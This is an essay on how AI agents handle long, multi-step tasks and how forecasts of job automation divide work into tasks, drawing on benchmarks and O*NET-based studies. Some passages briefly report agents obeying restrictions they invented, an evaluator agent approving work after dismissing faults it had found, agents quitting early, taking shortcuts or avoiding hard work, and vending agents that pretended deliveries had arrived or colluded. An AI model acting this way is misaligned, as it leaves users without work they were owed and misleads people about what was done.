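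GPT-5 completed 46.3% of the chores without this system and 88.1% with it. Small corrections alone raised completion to 69.4%, and diagnosis alone raised it to 53.0%. Replanning added about 19 percentage points on top of the small corrections, but only about 7 by itself. The model could write a useful new plan, but a fixed rule decided when it should. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so we can't tell from this result whether current models still need that rule.

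Agents struggle to keep track of progress even when they have all the information they need. Albayaydh and colleagues describe experiments from 2025 in which agents completed 40% to 50% of short web tasks, but less than 10% when researchers placed the same tasks inside a longer history, with the relevant facts still available. The agents mostly lost sight of the objective and repeated unhelpful actions.

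In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a study of 23,392 attempts, giving agents a written memory of what they had done never made them more reliable on long tasks, and it made six of ten models worse. The study recommends dividing the work into shorter subtasks and restarting the agent at each boundary, though someone has to choose the boundaries. It estimates the gain from the difference in success between short and long tasks. This assumes that a piece of a long task is as easy as a separate short one, which Zhao's arithmetic chains suggest is not always true.

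*LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) proposes a stricter record that contains only verified facts. One agent carries out a subtask, and the system checks the result against the files or environment before adding to the record. A manager agent then works out the next subtask from that record and the original goal. The system discards the first agent's working history after each round, so a mistaken belief that the work is finished is less likely to carry over.

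### Coding projects with an imposed structure

The experiments so far last minutes or a few dozen steps. Developers have also reported on agents that work for hours or weeks. These reports usually cover one or two projects and have no control group, but they describe which decisions the agents made. Much of what the agents do depends on the harness, the software that starts a model's sessions, passes information between them and gives the model tools.

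In November 2025, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* addressed coding projects too long for a single session. The user wrote a detailed specification, a model turned it into a list of subtasks, and a coding agent worked on one feature at a time. According to ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025), agents had been losing their memory between sessions, so they left features incomplete, repeated work or ended the project too early. With the list and progress files, the agent could see in each new session what it had done in earlier ones, and the rule of one feature at a time limited how much it could attempt.

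In early 2026, Anthropic described a harness that let models make more of these decisions. The user wrote only one to four sentences, which a planner agent expanded into a full specification. A generator agent built one feature at a time. Before each stage, the generator and an evaluator agent agreed on what would count as finished. Afterward, the evaluator used the application as a customer would and sent it back if it failed.

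The engineer compared this harness with a single agent, both using Claude Opus 4.5, on a request for software that makes video games. The single agent's program seemed right at first, but its layout wasted space and characters in the game didn't respond to the controls. With the full harness, the game was playable, though the run cost over 20 times as much. This was only one comparison, and the engineer who built the harness judged the result.

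The evaluator, an AI agent that decided whether each stage was finished, was the hardest part to get right. In early runs it found faults, dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. It took the engineer several rounds of reading its logs and rewriting its instructions before its judgments were reasonable.

When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer removed the feature-by-feature stages, and the generator still worked coherently for more than two hours. Without the planner, though, the generator started building immediately and produced an application with fewer features. The evaluator remained useful on difficult projects. In a music-production program, it found that users couldn't move clips along the timeline and that the record button captured no sound. The newer model could organise the building work itself, but it did better when other agents set the scope and checked whether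 the work was finished.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end tasks early as it neared its context limit, so the engineers added context resets to the harness. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, which made the resets unnecessary. A forecast based on the structure that today's agents need can similarly become outdated when newer models no longer need it.

### Coding agents that choose their own work

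*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes a project with less of this structure. Sixteen Opus 4.6 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Carlini set the goal, provided the tests and gave some agents special roles, such as removing duplicate code or improving the documentation. No manager assigned the rest of the work, so each agent chose a problem, usually the "next most obvious" one, and claimed it by writing a file that the others could see.

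After two weeks and almost $20,000, the agents had written a 100,000-line compiler that could compile Linux for three types of processor. For one of them, it still relied on GCC, an established compiler, to produce the code for an early stage of startup. The agents chose thousands of small steps without asking anyone what to do next, which is strong evidence that AI can select its own subtasks.

The tests helped the agents a great deal, though. Each failing test identified a separate problem, so the test suite was effectively a list of subtasks. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and other feedback, and he warns that an agent will solve the wrong problem if the tests are poor.

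The method stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel. Compiling it was a single large task, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, and sixteen agents were no more useful than one. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files with GCC and leaving a random selection to the agents' compiler, so that different agents would find different bugs. The agents could then choose their own work again, but a person had worked out how to divide it.

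Late in the project, the agents also began to break existing features whenever they added new ones. Carlini introduced automatic tests to prevent this. The tests helped, but new work still often broke existing features as the compiler approached the limit of what the model could do.

The software company Cursor had less success with agents of equal status. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents first chose their own tasks and claimed them in a shared file. They held tasks for too long or forgot to release them, so twenty agents worked at the speed of two or three. A better system for claiming tasks fixed that problem, but the agents then avoided difficult work and made small, safe changes, and the project went for long periods without progress.

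Cursor therefore divided the decisions among agents. Planners studied the code and created subtasks, workers completed them, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. With this arrangement, hundreds of agents spent close to a week building a web browser and wrote over a million lines of code. AI still made all the decisions about what to work on, but people had decided which agents could make those decisions.

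Carlini's agents may have needed less separate planning because the failing tests gave them concrete problems to pick from. The models and projects also differed, so comparing the two reports doesn't show whether separate planners are necessary. Lin reports that planners still don't resume automatically when their subtasks are complete, some agents run for far too long, and the system needs periodic fresh starts to stop agents drifting from the goal. Lin also found that Opus 4.5 tended to stop earlier and take more shortcuts than GPT-5.2, so a model that rarely stopped early any more in one company's harness could still seem to stop too soon in another's.

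### Agents that run a business

An agent running a business has a goal but no natural list of subtasks. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), a simulation by Andon Labs, an agent manages a vending machine. It decides when to order stock, what to charge and what to do next. Each subtask is simple, but the agents of early 2025 often did worse as the simulation went on. Some acted as if deliveries had arrived when they hadn't, or got stuck in unproductive loops.

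A harder version runs for a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refund requests. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, and that even top models earn only a small fraction of that. The estimate is a calculation rather than a measured human score, but it can still be useful. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported in August that Claude Opus 5 did best in a competitive version, with an average balance of $11,182. That figure isn't directly comparable with the estimate because competing machines change how much an agent can earn.

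Results from real shops look better for AI. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month, with instructions to make a profit by stocking popular products. The shop lost money, and Anthropic later reported that employees had persuaded the agent to sell them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Anthropic and Andon Labs then changed the set-up and upgraded the model.

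In June 2026, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that the vending business had become "a bit boring" because the agent did so well. He doubted people could do much better. The company had moved on to shops and cafés where, he said, agents hire staff and manage supplies without a human decision-maker. Petersson has a commercial interest in these businesses and did not compare the agent with a human manager. A small office shop also leaves less room for clever strategy than the simulation does, which may explain why he sees little left to improve there.

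A forecaster can't tell from a bank balance which kind of decision went wrong. An agent could lose money because it ordered the wrong stock, or because it forgot to place a sensible order it had already planned. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark with vending machines at several sites, makes the same point about final outcomes in general and measures different parts of the operation separately.

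*OptionWorld* (2026) examines that kind of failure more directly. Its agents act as personal assistants for 60 simulated days without being given a list of subtasks. They have to discover what the user needs from daily events and records, then keep track of unfinished work, deadlines and what they are allowed to do next. The paper tests six systems in eight simulated worlds, with three runs of each.

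In nearly half of the failures, the agent had obtained the main facts in time. Common problems included failing to combine facts, not following up or retrying when it could, and obeying restrictions it had invented. For instance, an assistant might learn that a clinic has no free appointments this week and never ask about next week. Forgetting explains only some of these cases. In more than a third of the failures with saved inputs, the main facts were still in the agent's input for its last valid decision.

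## Occupational task lists and the forecasts built on them

In all of those experiments, researchers chose the AI system's tasks. A forecast for a whole economy has to start from the work people already do, and forecasters usually use O*NET's descriptions of that work for the United States. The Labor Department didn't design O*NET to measure automation. O*NET's task lists describe what a job involves fairly well, but they contain little about how a worker gets from one task to the next.

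### What the lists leave out

Labour-market analysts provided the first O*NET data, and surveys of workers and experts have updated them since, as Frey and Osborne explained in *The Future of Employment* (2013). The 2019 database has 19,281 task statements for 879 occupations, or about 22 per occupation. It also has ratings of each task's importance, its frequency, and the share of people in the occupation who do it.

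One task listed for tax preparers is to prepare, or help prepare, "simple to complex tax returns for individuals or small businesses". In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026) note that this single entry covers gathering the client's documents, computing taxable income, entering the data, reviewing the return, talking to the client and authorising the submission.

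Other task statements are even broader. A lecturer's list might have an entry for teaching economics to undergraduates, which includes planning the syllabus, choosing readings, writing and delivering lectures, answering questions, and setting and marking an exam. If the lecturer learns from a quiz halfway through the term that most of the class has misunderstood how prices respond to a shortage, they must decide whether to go back over the topic and, if so, what to drop. That decision might take five minutes, but it affects every later lecture.

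O*NET doesn't record the order of tasks or how long they take. A frequency rating can show that a lecturer marks essays every week, but not whether the marking takes one hour or ten. The task lists include some decisions, such as a journalist's choice of topics, but they leave out moving between tasks and noticing that a task needs to be redone.

Forecasters who fill the gap by weighting work by time give such choices almost no weight. A one-minute choice makes up 0.2% of an eight-hour task, so an AI system that always got it wrong would lose only 0.2 points on a 100-point time-weighted score, even though it might fail the whole task every time.

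### 47% or 9%

Frey and Osborne wanted to know which US jobs computers could take over within a decade or two. Together with a group of machine-learning researchers, they read the O*NET descriptions of 70 occupations they felt confident about. At this stage they applied a strict weakest-link rule, labelling an occupation automatable only if they thought computers could do every one of its tasks.

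For the other 632 occupations, Frey and Osborne used nine O*NET ratings of things they considered hard for machines, including manual dexterity, originality, negotiation and caring for others, instead of going through each occupation's tasks. On the dexterity scale, screwing in a light bulb is low, packing oranges quickly is medium and open-heart surgery is high. They fitted a statistical model to the 70 labelled occupations to relate these ratings to the labels, then used it to give all 702 occupations a probability of being automatable. Occupations with a probability above 70% employed 47% of US workers.

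Frey and Osborne tested the model by training it on half of the labels and checking it against the other half. It ranked an automatable occupation above a non-automatable one about 89% of the time. This shows that their judgments were consistent with the O*NET ratings, but not that they were right. Frey and Osborne also knew that the ratings could mislead. They mention earlier rankings of how easily jobs could move abroad, in which lawyers and judges were among the easiest to move and data-entry work was almost impossible to move.

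Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that people in high-risk occupations still do many things that are hard to automate, such as dealing with others face to face. People with the same job title also do different work. The three economists therefore used PIAAC, an international survey of adults that asks individual workers what they do in their jobs. They estimated how Frey and Osborne's probabilities varied with the tasks and characteristics that US respondents reported, and used that relationship to calculate a probability for each worker. With the same 70% threshold, the share of US jobs at high risk fell to 9%. The average across 21 countries was also 9%, with national shares ranging from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria.

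The change from occupations to individual workers matters partly because of the threshold. If an occupation has 1,000 workers and a probability of 75%, Frey and Osborne's method counts all 1,000 as high risk. But if 300 of the workers have a probability of 90% and the other 700 have a probability just under 69%, the average is still 75% and only 300 count as high risk. Variation can also put some workers above the threshold in an occupation that averages 65%. Most of Frey and Osborne's probabilities were towards the two extremes, however, so allowing for variation among workers moved more of them below the threshold than above it.

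The studies also differ in ways other than how finely they divide work. The second study used workers' reports about their own jobs instead of O*NET's ratings, and its survey asked about broad activities rather than the tasks of a particular occupation. It also added a statistical estimation step, which tends to pull predictions towards the middle and so away from a high threshold. The 38-point gap therefore doesn't measure the effect of finer division alone. The 9% also isn't an independent estimate of what machines can do, because it starts from Frey and Osborne's probabilities.

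### How the forecasts look in 2026

Thirteen years after the first study, the United States has not lost close to 47% of its jobs. Dominski and colleagues found no significant fall in total employment between early 2023 and mid-2026 in the occupations where AI's abilities had grown most, compared with other occupations.

Both numbers were estimates of what machines could do, not predictions of job losses, so this doesn't make 9% the better forecast. Frey and Osborne did not forecast how the mix of occupations would change. Arntz and colleagues gave three reasons why jobs at risk should not count as jobs lost: firms adopt technology slowly, workers switch to other tasks, and new technology creates jobs. Frey and Osborne also acknowledged that nobody can tell for certain whether an occupation is automatable until someone automates it.

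It's easier to compare the order in which they expected occupations to become automatable. Frey and Osborne thought computers were unlikely to take over jobs that need creativity or social intelligence within a decade or two, and gave the example that dishwashers were at higher risk than public relations specialists. In Dominski and colleagues' ratings for 2026, however, proofreaders, technical writers and a group of media and communication workers are among the ten occupations whose exposure has risen most since before ChatGPT, while dishwashers are among the ten whose exposure has risen least. Part of this contrast arises because the raters were instructed that AI could not complete physical work at any stage. But the rise for writing jobs doesn't depend on that instruction, and a forecaster in 2013 who trusted the creativity ratings would have missed it.

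Some of Frey and Osborne's other forecasts were more accurate. They wrote that much of software engineers' work might soon be automatable and put most office and administrative support work at high risk. In Dominski and colleagues' data, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% for each standard deviation increase in exposure, mainly because of declines in office and customer-service jobs. The economists don't claim that AI caused this fall. Unemployment among these young workers did not rise, which suggests that fewer were entering the jobs.

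### Rating each task for exposure

After ChatGPT appeared, researchers turned from whole occupations to single task statements. The most influential early example is *GPTs Are GPTs*, which Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock first released in 2023. For each O*NET task, both human raters and GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time it takes with no loss of quality. They put a task in one category if the model alone could do this, in another if it would need extra software, and in a third if it could not. A fourth category covered tasks that would need the model to handle images.

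A task that takes half as long with AI still needs a person for the remaining time, so a high share of tasks can be exposed without any being automated. The ratings also don't predict whether firms will adopt AI or whether the affected workers will gain or lose from it. This is why Acemoglu's estimate needed further assumptions about costs.

The ratings also depend heavily on the rater. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication in which three more recent models applied the same rules word for word. One model's average exposure rating was 3.6 times another's.

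### Cutting 19,281 tasks into 99,157 subtasks

Dominski and colleagues thought many O*NET statements were too mixed to rate as a whole. They had a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, divide every task into subtasks and estimate each subtask's share of the task's time. Three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then rated the subtasks for four stages of technology: machine learning before ChatGPT, chatbots, reasoning models and agents.

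For each subtask, the raters estimated the share of time AI could save (*A*), whether AI could complete it alone to a professional standard (*B*), and whether people kept an advantage in it (*C*). Averaging over a task's subtasks, weighted by time, gives three numbers from 0 to 100. The exposure score is

*E* = (*A* + *B* + (100 − *C*)) / 3.

The table gives some of Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings for the tax return.

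| Subtask | Share of time | Time saved by reasoning models | Time saved by agents | Agent can do it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather and review documents | 20% | 40% | 50% | Yes |
| Compute income, deductions and credits | 25% | 55% | 60% | Yes |
| Enter the data | 20% | 60% | 70% | Yes |
| Review the return | 15% | 60% | 65% | Yes |
| Communicate with the client | 12% | 25% | 30% | No |
| Authorise the submission | 8% | 30% | 35% | No |
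| Whole task | 100% | 48% | 55% | 80% of the time |

An agent gets 80 out of 100 for completing this task, although a person still has to deal with the client and authorise every return. The average measures how much of the work AI could take over, which is useful for studying jobs, but under a weakest-link rule the task is not automated.

In the same example, the result of a yes-or-no rule such as the one in *GPTs Are GPTs* depends on how finely the work is divided. Reasoning models save 48% of the time on the whole return, just under the rule's 50% threshold, so the task would count as unexposed. If the rule were applied to each subtask instead, three would count as exposed, and those three take up 60% of the time.

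Splitting tasks also raised the scores in practice. When the same three models rated each O*NET task as a whole, their average exposure scores for agents were lower than those from the subtasks: 32.6 instead of 47.1 for Claude, 33.7 instead of 42.7 for Gemini, and 38.9 instead of 40.9 for GPT. The prompts also differed in other ways, since the whole-task version included all the questions at once and called for percentages, while the subtask version called for yes-or-no answers. Still, a forecaster using Claude's ratings would find AI about 45% more capable after dividing the same work into subtasks.

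The prompt probably had a large influence on how tasks were divided. It specified three to seven subtasks, and 65% of tasks received exactly five, the middle of that range. Another 25% received six and 10% received four. Only three tasks were divided into three subtasks, and none into seven. Real tasks surely vary more. A typical university teacher's task list includes doing research in a field and publishing the findings, which might take weeks or years, but the prompt set the same limit of seven subtasks for this as for filling in a form. The number of subtasks therefore doesn't show how many chances an AI system has to fail.

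The prompt also left little room for listing the choice of the next subtask as a subtask of its own. The model had to list subtasks in the usual order and avoid very small steps. The category for decisions covered only those in which deciding "is itself the work product", such as approving a loan, and these take up 6% of all task time. If a tax preparer discovers during the review that a document is missing and has to go back to the client, the list has no entry for that decision. The raters read a description of agents as able to plan work and adjust it along the way, but prone to errors that build up over long chains. They could consider this when judging a subtask, but they never judged the choice between subtasks separately.

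### Does the finer list predict better?

Dominski and colleagues compared both sets of scores with a survey of US workers' use of generative AI in their jobs. Across 141 occupations, the increase in exposure from the first stage to reasoning models correlated with adoption at 0.74 for subtasks and 0.70 for whole tasks. For the increase up to agents, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.70. With GPT's ratings alone, whole tasks had the higher correlation on both measures, at 0.75 compared with 0.72 and 0.76 compared with 0.75.

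They also put the two scores into one regression, which estimates how much each adds once the other is known. The subtask score kept its coefficient and the whole-task score's fell to zero. This sounds decisive, but a small difference can produce it when two scores are nearly the same. If the scores have correlations *r*ₛ (subtask) and *r*_w (whole task) with adoption, and a correlation ρ with each other, the standardised coefficient on the whole-task score is

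(*r*_w − ρ*r*ₛ) / (1 − ρ²).

With correlations of 0.74 for subtasks and 0.70 for whole tasks, the whole-task coefficient is zero when ρ is about 0.95. If ρ stays there but the whole-task correlation is 0.72, the coefficients become about 0.56 for subtasks and 0.19 for whole tasks, so the whole-task score is useful again. With 141 occupations, each correlation has a sampling error of roughly 0.04, although the two errors would be partly correlated.

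The evidence for finer splitting is therefore weak. The older ratings from *GPTs Are GPTs*, which don't use subtasks, reach 0.73. The three models' ratings also agreed slightly more for whole tasks, and in a test with one model, whole-task ratings varied slightly less between runs. Dominski and colleagues claim only a modest gain in predicting use. Their main arguments for subtasks are that readers can inspect them and that whole-task ratings cluster on round numbers, which are good practical reasons. Adoption is also the wrong outcome for testing a forecast of automation, because an accountant who asks a chatbot to word an email counts as an adopter.

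### Working hours inferred from job adverts

Job adverts can show how work differs between people with the same title. Ledingham and colleagues used a language model to extract 2.7 million tasks from 283,484 adverts for jobs in the UK Civil Service. They then used eight models to estimate how much of each task current AI could do, on a scale from 0 to 1. Differences between tasks within the same job accounted for 65% of the variation in these scores, while profession and grade together explained only 4%. This supports Arntz and colleagues' objection to giving everyone in an occupation the same probability of automation.

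The choice of list also changed the average. Economists averaged 0.39 across 2,818 adverts, 0.53 on O*NET's list of 13 tasks, and 0.61 on an international list of 12. The gaps for lawyers and human-resources managers were much smaller. Some of the gap for economists may reflect real differences in the work, since a government economist in London doesn't do quite the same job as the average American economist.

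Adverts don't state how long each task takes, so the researchers assumed that employers list the biggest duties first. Each task gets three-quarters of the weight of the one before it:

weight of task *j* ∝ 0.75^(*j* − 1).

One advert for a project support officer lists seven duties. The first is arranging meetings and taking minutes, and the last is helping to monitor spending. Nobody measured how long each duty takes. In a 37-hour week, the formula gives the first duty almost 11 hours and the last just under 2, while equal weights would give each duty a little over 5.

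Ledingham and colleagues tried steeper and flatter weights, including equal ones, and report that their results did not change materially. That makes sense for averages over thousands of jobs if the duties at the top of an advert are about as easy for AI as those at the bottom. The choice of weights matters more when they convert the weights back into hours. In one exercise, they used a model to redesign 10,000 jobs around AI and estimated that the redesign freed an average of about 2.7 hours a week in the jobs where it saved any time. They calculated those hours from each task's position in the list, so the estimate largely reflects the assumed weights.

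The number of tasks also depends on who or what extracts them from a job advert. In a sample of 200 adverts, the model found an average of 12 tasks per advert and a human reviewer found 8. From one rather vague advert for a senior project manager, the model extracted four tasks, including leading the team day to day and playing a key role in governance. The reviewer extracted only two tasks, and neither of these was among them.

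### Asking workers to judge the results

Exposure scores are opinions about what AI could do. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) instead had AI attempt tasks and asked people with experience of the work to judge the results. The first version, which the research group MIT FutureTech released in March, covered over 3,000 O*NET tasks and more than 17,000 evaluations. An update in July covered 6,648 tasks and over 60,000 evaluations.

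The researchers used GPT-4 to select O*NET tasks that a language model might shorten by at least 10%. They collected one or two written examples of each task and kept those that workers considered realistic. Five of 41 models answered each example. Workers then rated the answers from 1 to 9 by how a manager would judge them, where 7 or more meant usable without edits. The models met this standard 60% of the time. They did at least as well as an average worker 50% of the time and better 27% of the time.

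Mertens and colleagues found that models' success depended little on how long a task takes a person. Making a task ten times longer reduced the log-odds of success, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), by 0.27, which would lower a 60% success rate to about 53%. In Ord's half-life model, the same increase in length would lower it to 0.6%. Newer models outperformed older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks. From the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, the success rate of leading models on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from 60% to over 70%.

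The researchers call this pattern a rising tide. In a crashing wave, by contrast, AI goes quickly from failing almost all tasks of a certain length to completing almost all of them. They associate the crashing wave with METR's results on software tasks. The researchers had already found gradual, broad gains in the March version. With more data, the relationship between task length and success became slightly flatter, and the steepest estimates for particular groups of occupations disappeared.

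Such a flat curve may have several causes. The examples differ in difficulty for many reasons besides length, and workers' ratings are partly a matter of taste, so some good answers fail and some poor ones pass at every length. The set-up, in which the model gets a written request and returns a written answer, may also matter. On a long job, a person might spend much of their time finding out what the client wants, choosing what to work on and correcting course, and whoever wrote the example has already done some of that. If so, a request for a ten-hour report may give the model little more to decide than a request for a one-hour memo.

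The choice of tasks also limits what the success rates mean for whole jobs. Rates ranged from just under 50% for legal work to 69% for installation, maintenance and repair, but the study excluded purely physical work, so the 69% doesn't cover the physical repairs themselves.

A flat curve also means that the same progress can look slow when measured by success rate and fast when measured by task length. Doubling the length of a task lowers a model's success rate by only about 2 percentage points, so a gain of 8 to 10 points a year equals four or five doublings of task length. Mertens and colleagues estimate one doubling every 2.7 months. At that pace, AI would reach any given success rate on 24-hour tasks only about 22 months after reaching it on 5-minute tasks. Progress that is gradual for each task could therefore seem sudden to a firm that automates work only above, say, 90% reliability,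 because tasks of very different lengths would pass that mark within two years of each other.

If the trend continues, the researchers expect leading models to produce usable answers to most of these tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. (In March they had projected 80% to 95% by 2029.) They call this an upper bound because progress might slow down. But the calculation doesn't rule out faster progress, and their data end in the third quarter of 2025, so they don't cover the models of 2026. The projection also applies to each request separately. If an occupation has 22 tasks and AI has an independent 95% chance of producing a usable answer to each, it would produce usable answers to all 22 only 32% of the time.

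## Tests of whole tasks and projects

Researchers can avoid combining scores for subtasks by giving an AI system the whole task. The result then depends on which subtasks the system chooses as well as how well it carries them out. Because the test has a single outcome, it doesn't matter how a forecaster would have divided the task. This is the best answer to the problem that Finnveden and Michael discussed in 2020. It covers every decision the system makes during the test, but not the decisions people made beforehand, and people make many more of these for some tests than for others.

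### How METR measures a time horizon

METR runs the best-known tests of this kind. It assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing share-trading strategies run 30 times faster.

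METR timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts as a task's length. For 21 tasks it had no human times, so its researchers estimated them. AI agents then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to each agent's results:

chance of success = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which its chance of success is 50%. The horizon for 80% success was four to six times shorter. If an agent has a 50% horizon of 100 minutes and an 80% horizon of 20 minutes, its chance of success on a 500-minute task is 20% under this curve and 3% under Ord's constant-hazard model.

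Between 2019 and early 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* explains why forecasters found this measure useful. Nobody has built a benchmark hard enough for the AI of 2035, so forecasters have no scores on one to extrapolate, but they can put very different tests on the same scale by measuring how long the tasks take humans.

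The tests seem to include choosing the next subtask. Kwa and colleagues read the records of 63 failed runs and sorted the failures by cause.

| Cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| Repeating an action that had failed | 12 | 2 |
| Abandoning the task too early | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

The first three causes are all poor choices about what to do next, and they account for 24 of GPT-4's 31 failures and 24 of o1's 32. A benchmark that supplied each question in turn would have missed most of these failures. The errors also changed between the two models, though the sample is small and the models are old. The newer model, o1, rarely repeated a failed action but more often stopped too soon, on tasks harder than the ones GPT-4 had failed.

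METR also tries to exclude long tasks that are collections of short ones. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems doesn't count as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could each solve one. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

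### Messy work and newcomers

To see how the tasks differ from real work, Kwa and colleagues rated all but the shortest ones on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the task is novel, whether resources are limited, and whether the environment changes during the work. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. In the failed runs, agents also seemed to struggle when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information they had not been given.

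However, success rates rose at a similar pace on the messier and cleaner tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. This suggests that messiness shortens the horizon without slowing its growth, so a forecaster could assume the same growth rate from a lower starting point. The inference is weaker for jobs much messier than anything METR tested. Even the messier tasks had automatic scoring, which many real jobs lack. METR later found that agents' performance drops substantially when researchers judge the result as a whole instead of scoring it with an algorithm.

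Another difference is how much the human workers knew beforehand. When Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix issues in METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The agents succeeded as often as the contractors' times predicted, but less often than the maintainers' times predicted. A five-hour horizon for a newcomer could therefore correspond to between 17 minutes and an hour for someone who knows the code. METR recommends comparing its two-hour tasks with two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer.

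### Why doubling the horizon doesn't double automation

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how the graph of time horizons spread widely, often with the implication that AI would soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. In January 2026 METR published a list of the measure's limits by one of the original paper's main authors. A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work alone, and agents usually finish much faster than people do. The estimates are also imprecise. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Horizons also depend on the kind of work, and were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen than for software.

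A 50% success rate is also too low for some work, which is worth automating only at 98% reliability or more. Even where people can step in to fix mistakes, doubling the horizon doesn't halve their work, because the remaining failures are probably more complicated. Suppose an engineer has to help an agent ten times during a project, for six minutes each time. A better agent needs help only five times, but for ten minutes each time, because the problems take longer to understand. The engineer's time falls only from 60 minutes to 50. To find the time saved, researchers would have to measure how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing parts of the work themselves.

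None of METR's tasks involved a conversation with a person, which matters for very long horizons. If an AI had a horizon of three years, the tests couldn't show whether it could do a three-year project independently or only with the usual feedback from a manager. That feedback often consists of telling someone to stop what they're doing and work on something else, so the difference is largely in who chooses the next subtask.

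The results also depend on which tasks are in the set. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The estimated horizon fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

Errors in the human completion times affect the trend less than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks that few or no people had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people. METR may also have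 given harder tasks to stronger people, which could distort the doubling time as well as the horizons, but this has not been tested.

### Twenty-seven hours

By May 2026 these tasks had become too easy for the best models, and METR warned that horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR then built harder tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested. They were also improving on work that is hard to score.

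Some of that work requires judgment about what is worth doing. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, but its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models heavily on problems that a computer can check, which is harder to do for tasks like choosing a research direction, where success may take months to become clear.

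Even a 27-hour task leaves out the decisions that led to it. Before an engineer at a real firm spent eight hours speeding up the trading program, somebody would have noticed that it was slow, decided that speed mattered more than the engineers' other work, and set a target. After two hours, the engineer might discover that the firm was about to stop using the program, and switch to other work. In the test, the target is fixed and only the program's speed counts. Whoever took the task out of ordinary work had already divided that work into parts, and the AI only has to make the choices within one of them.

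Longer tasks reduce this problem because they include more of the choices that a list of short tasks would miss. A week's work, for example, includes many decisions about what to do on Tuesday given what happened on Monday, which a test of day-long tasks would leave out. Whole-task tests still don't cover the choice of the task itself, however long the task is.

### The same companies' own work

AI companies have begun to publish figures for the research tasks their staff do, and these figures are lower. OpenAI reported that its agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). If those tasks take three hours on average, a constant hazard of failure would put the 50% horizon at about 2.7 hours, a tenth of METR's figure.

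METR's comparison of contractors with maintainers may explain this apparent contradiction. If OpenAI's times are for researchers who know the company's code, newcomers might need 5 to 18 times as long, which is enough to account for the whole gap. The agents' success also depended heavily on the kind of work. They handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed about three-quarters of complex coding tasks for running trained models.

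Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares 80% horizons and finds a larger gap. For models of similar ability, he estimates that METR's method gives horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He also argues that the horizon on OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's graph would predict. He calculated his METR figures indirectly, from an index of scores on many other benchmarks.

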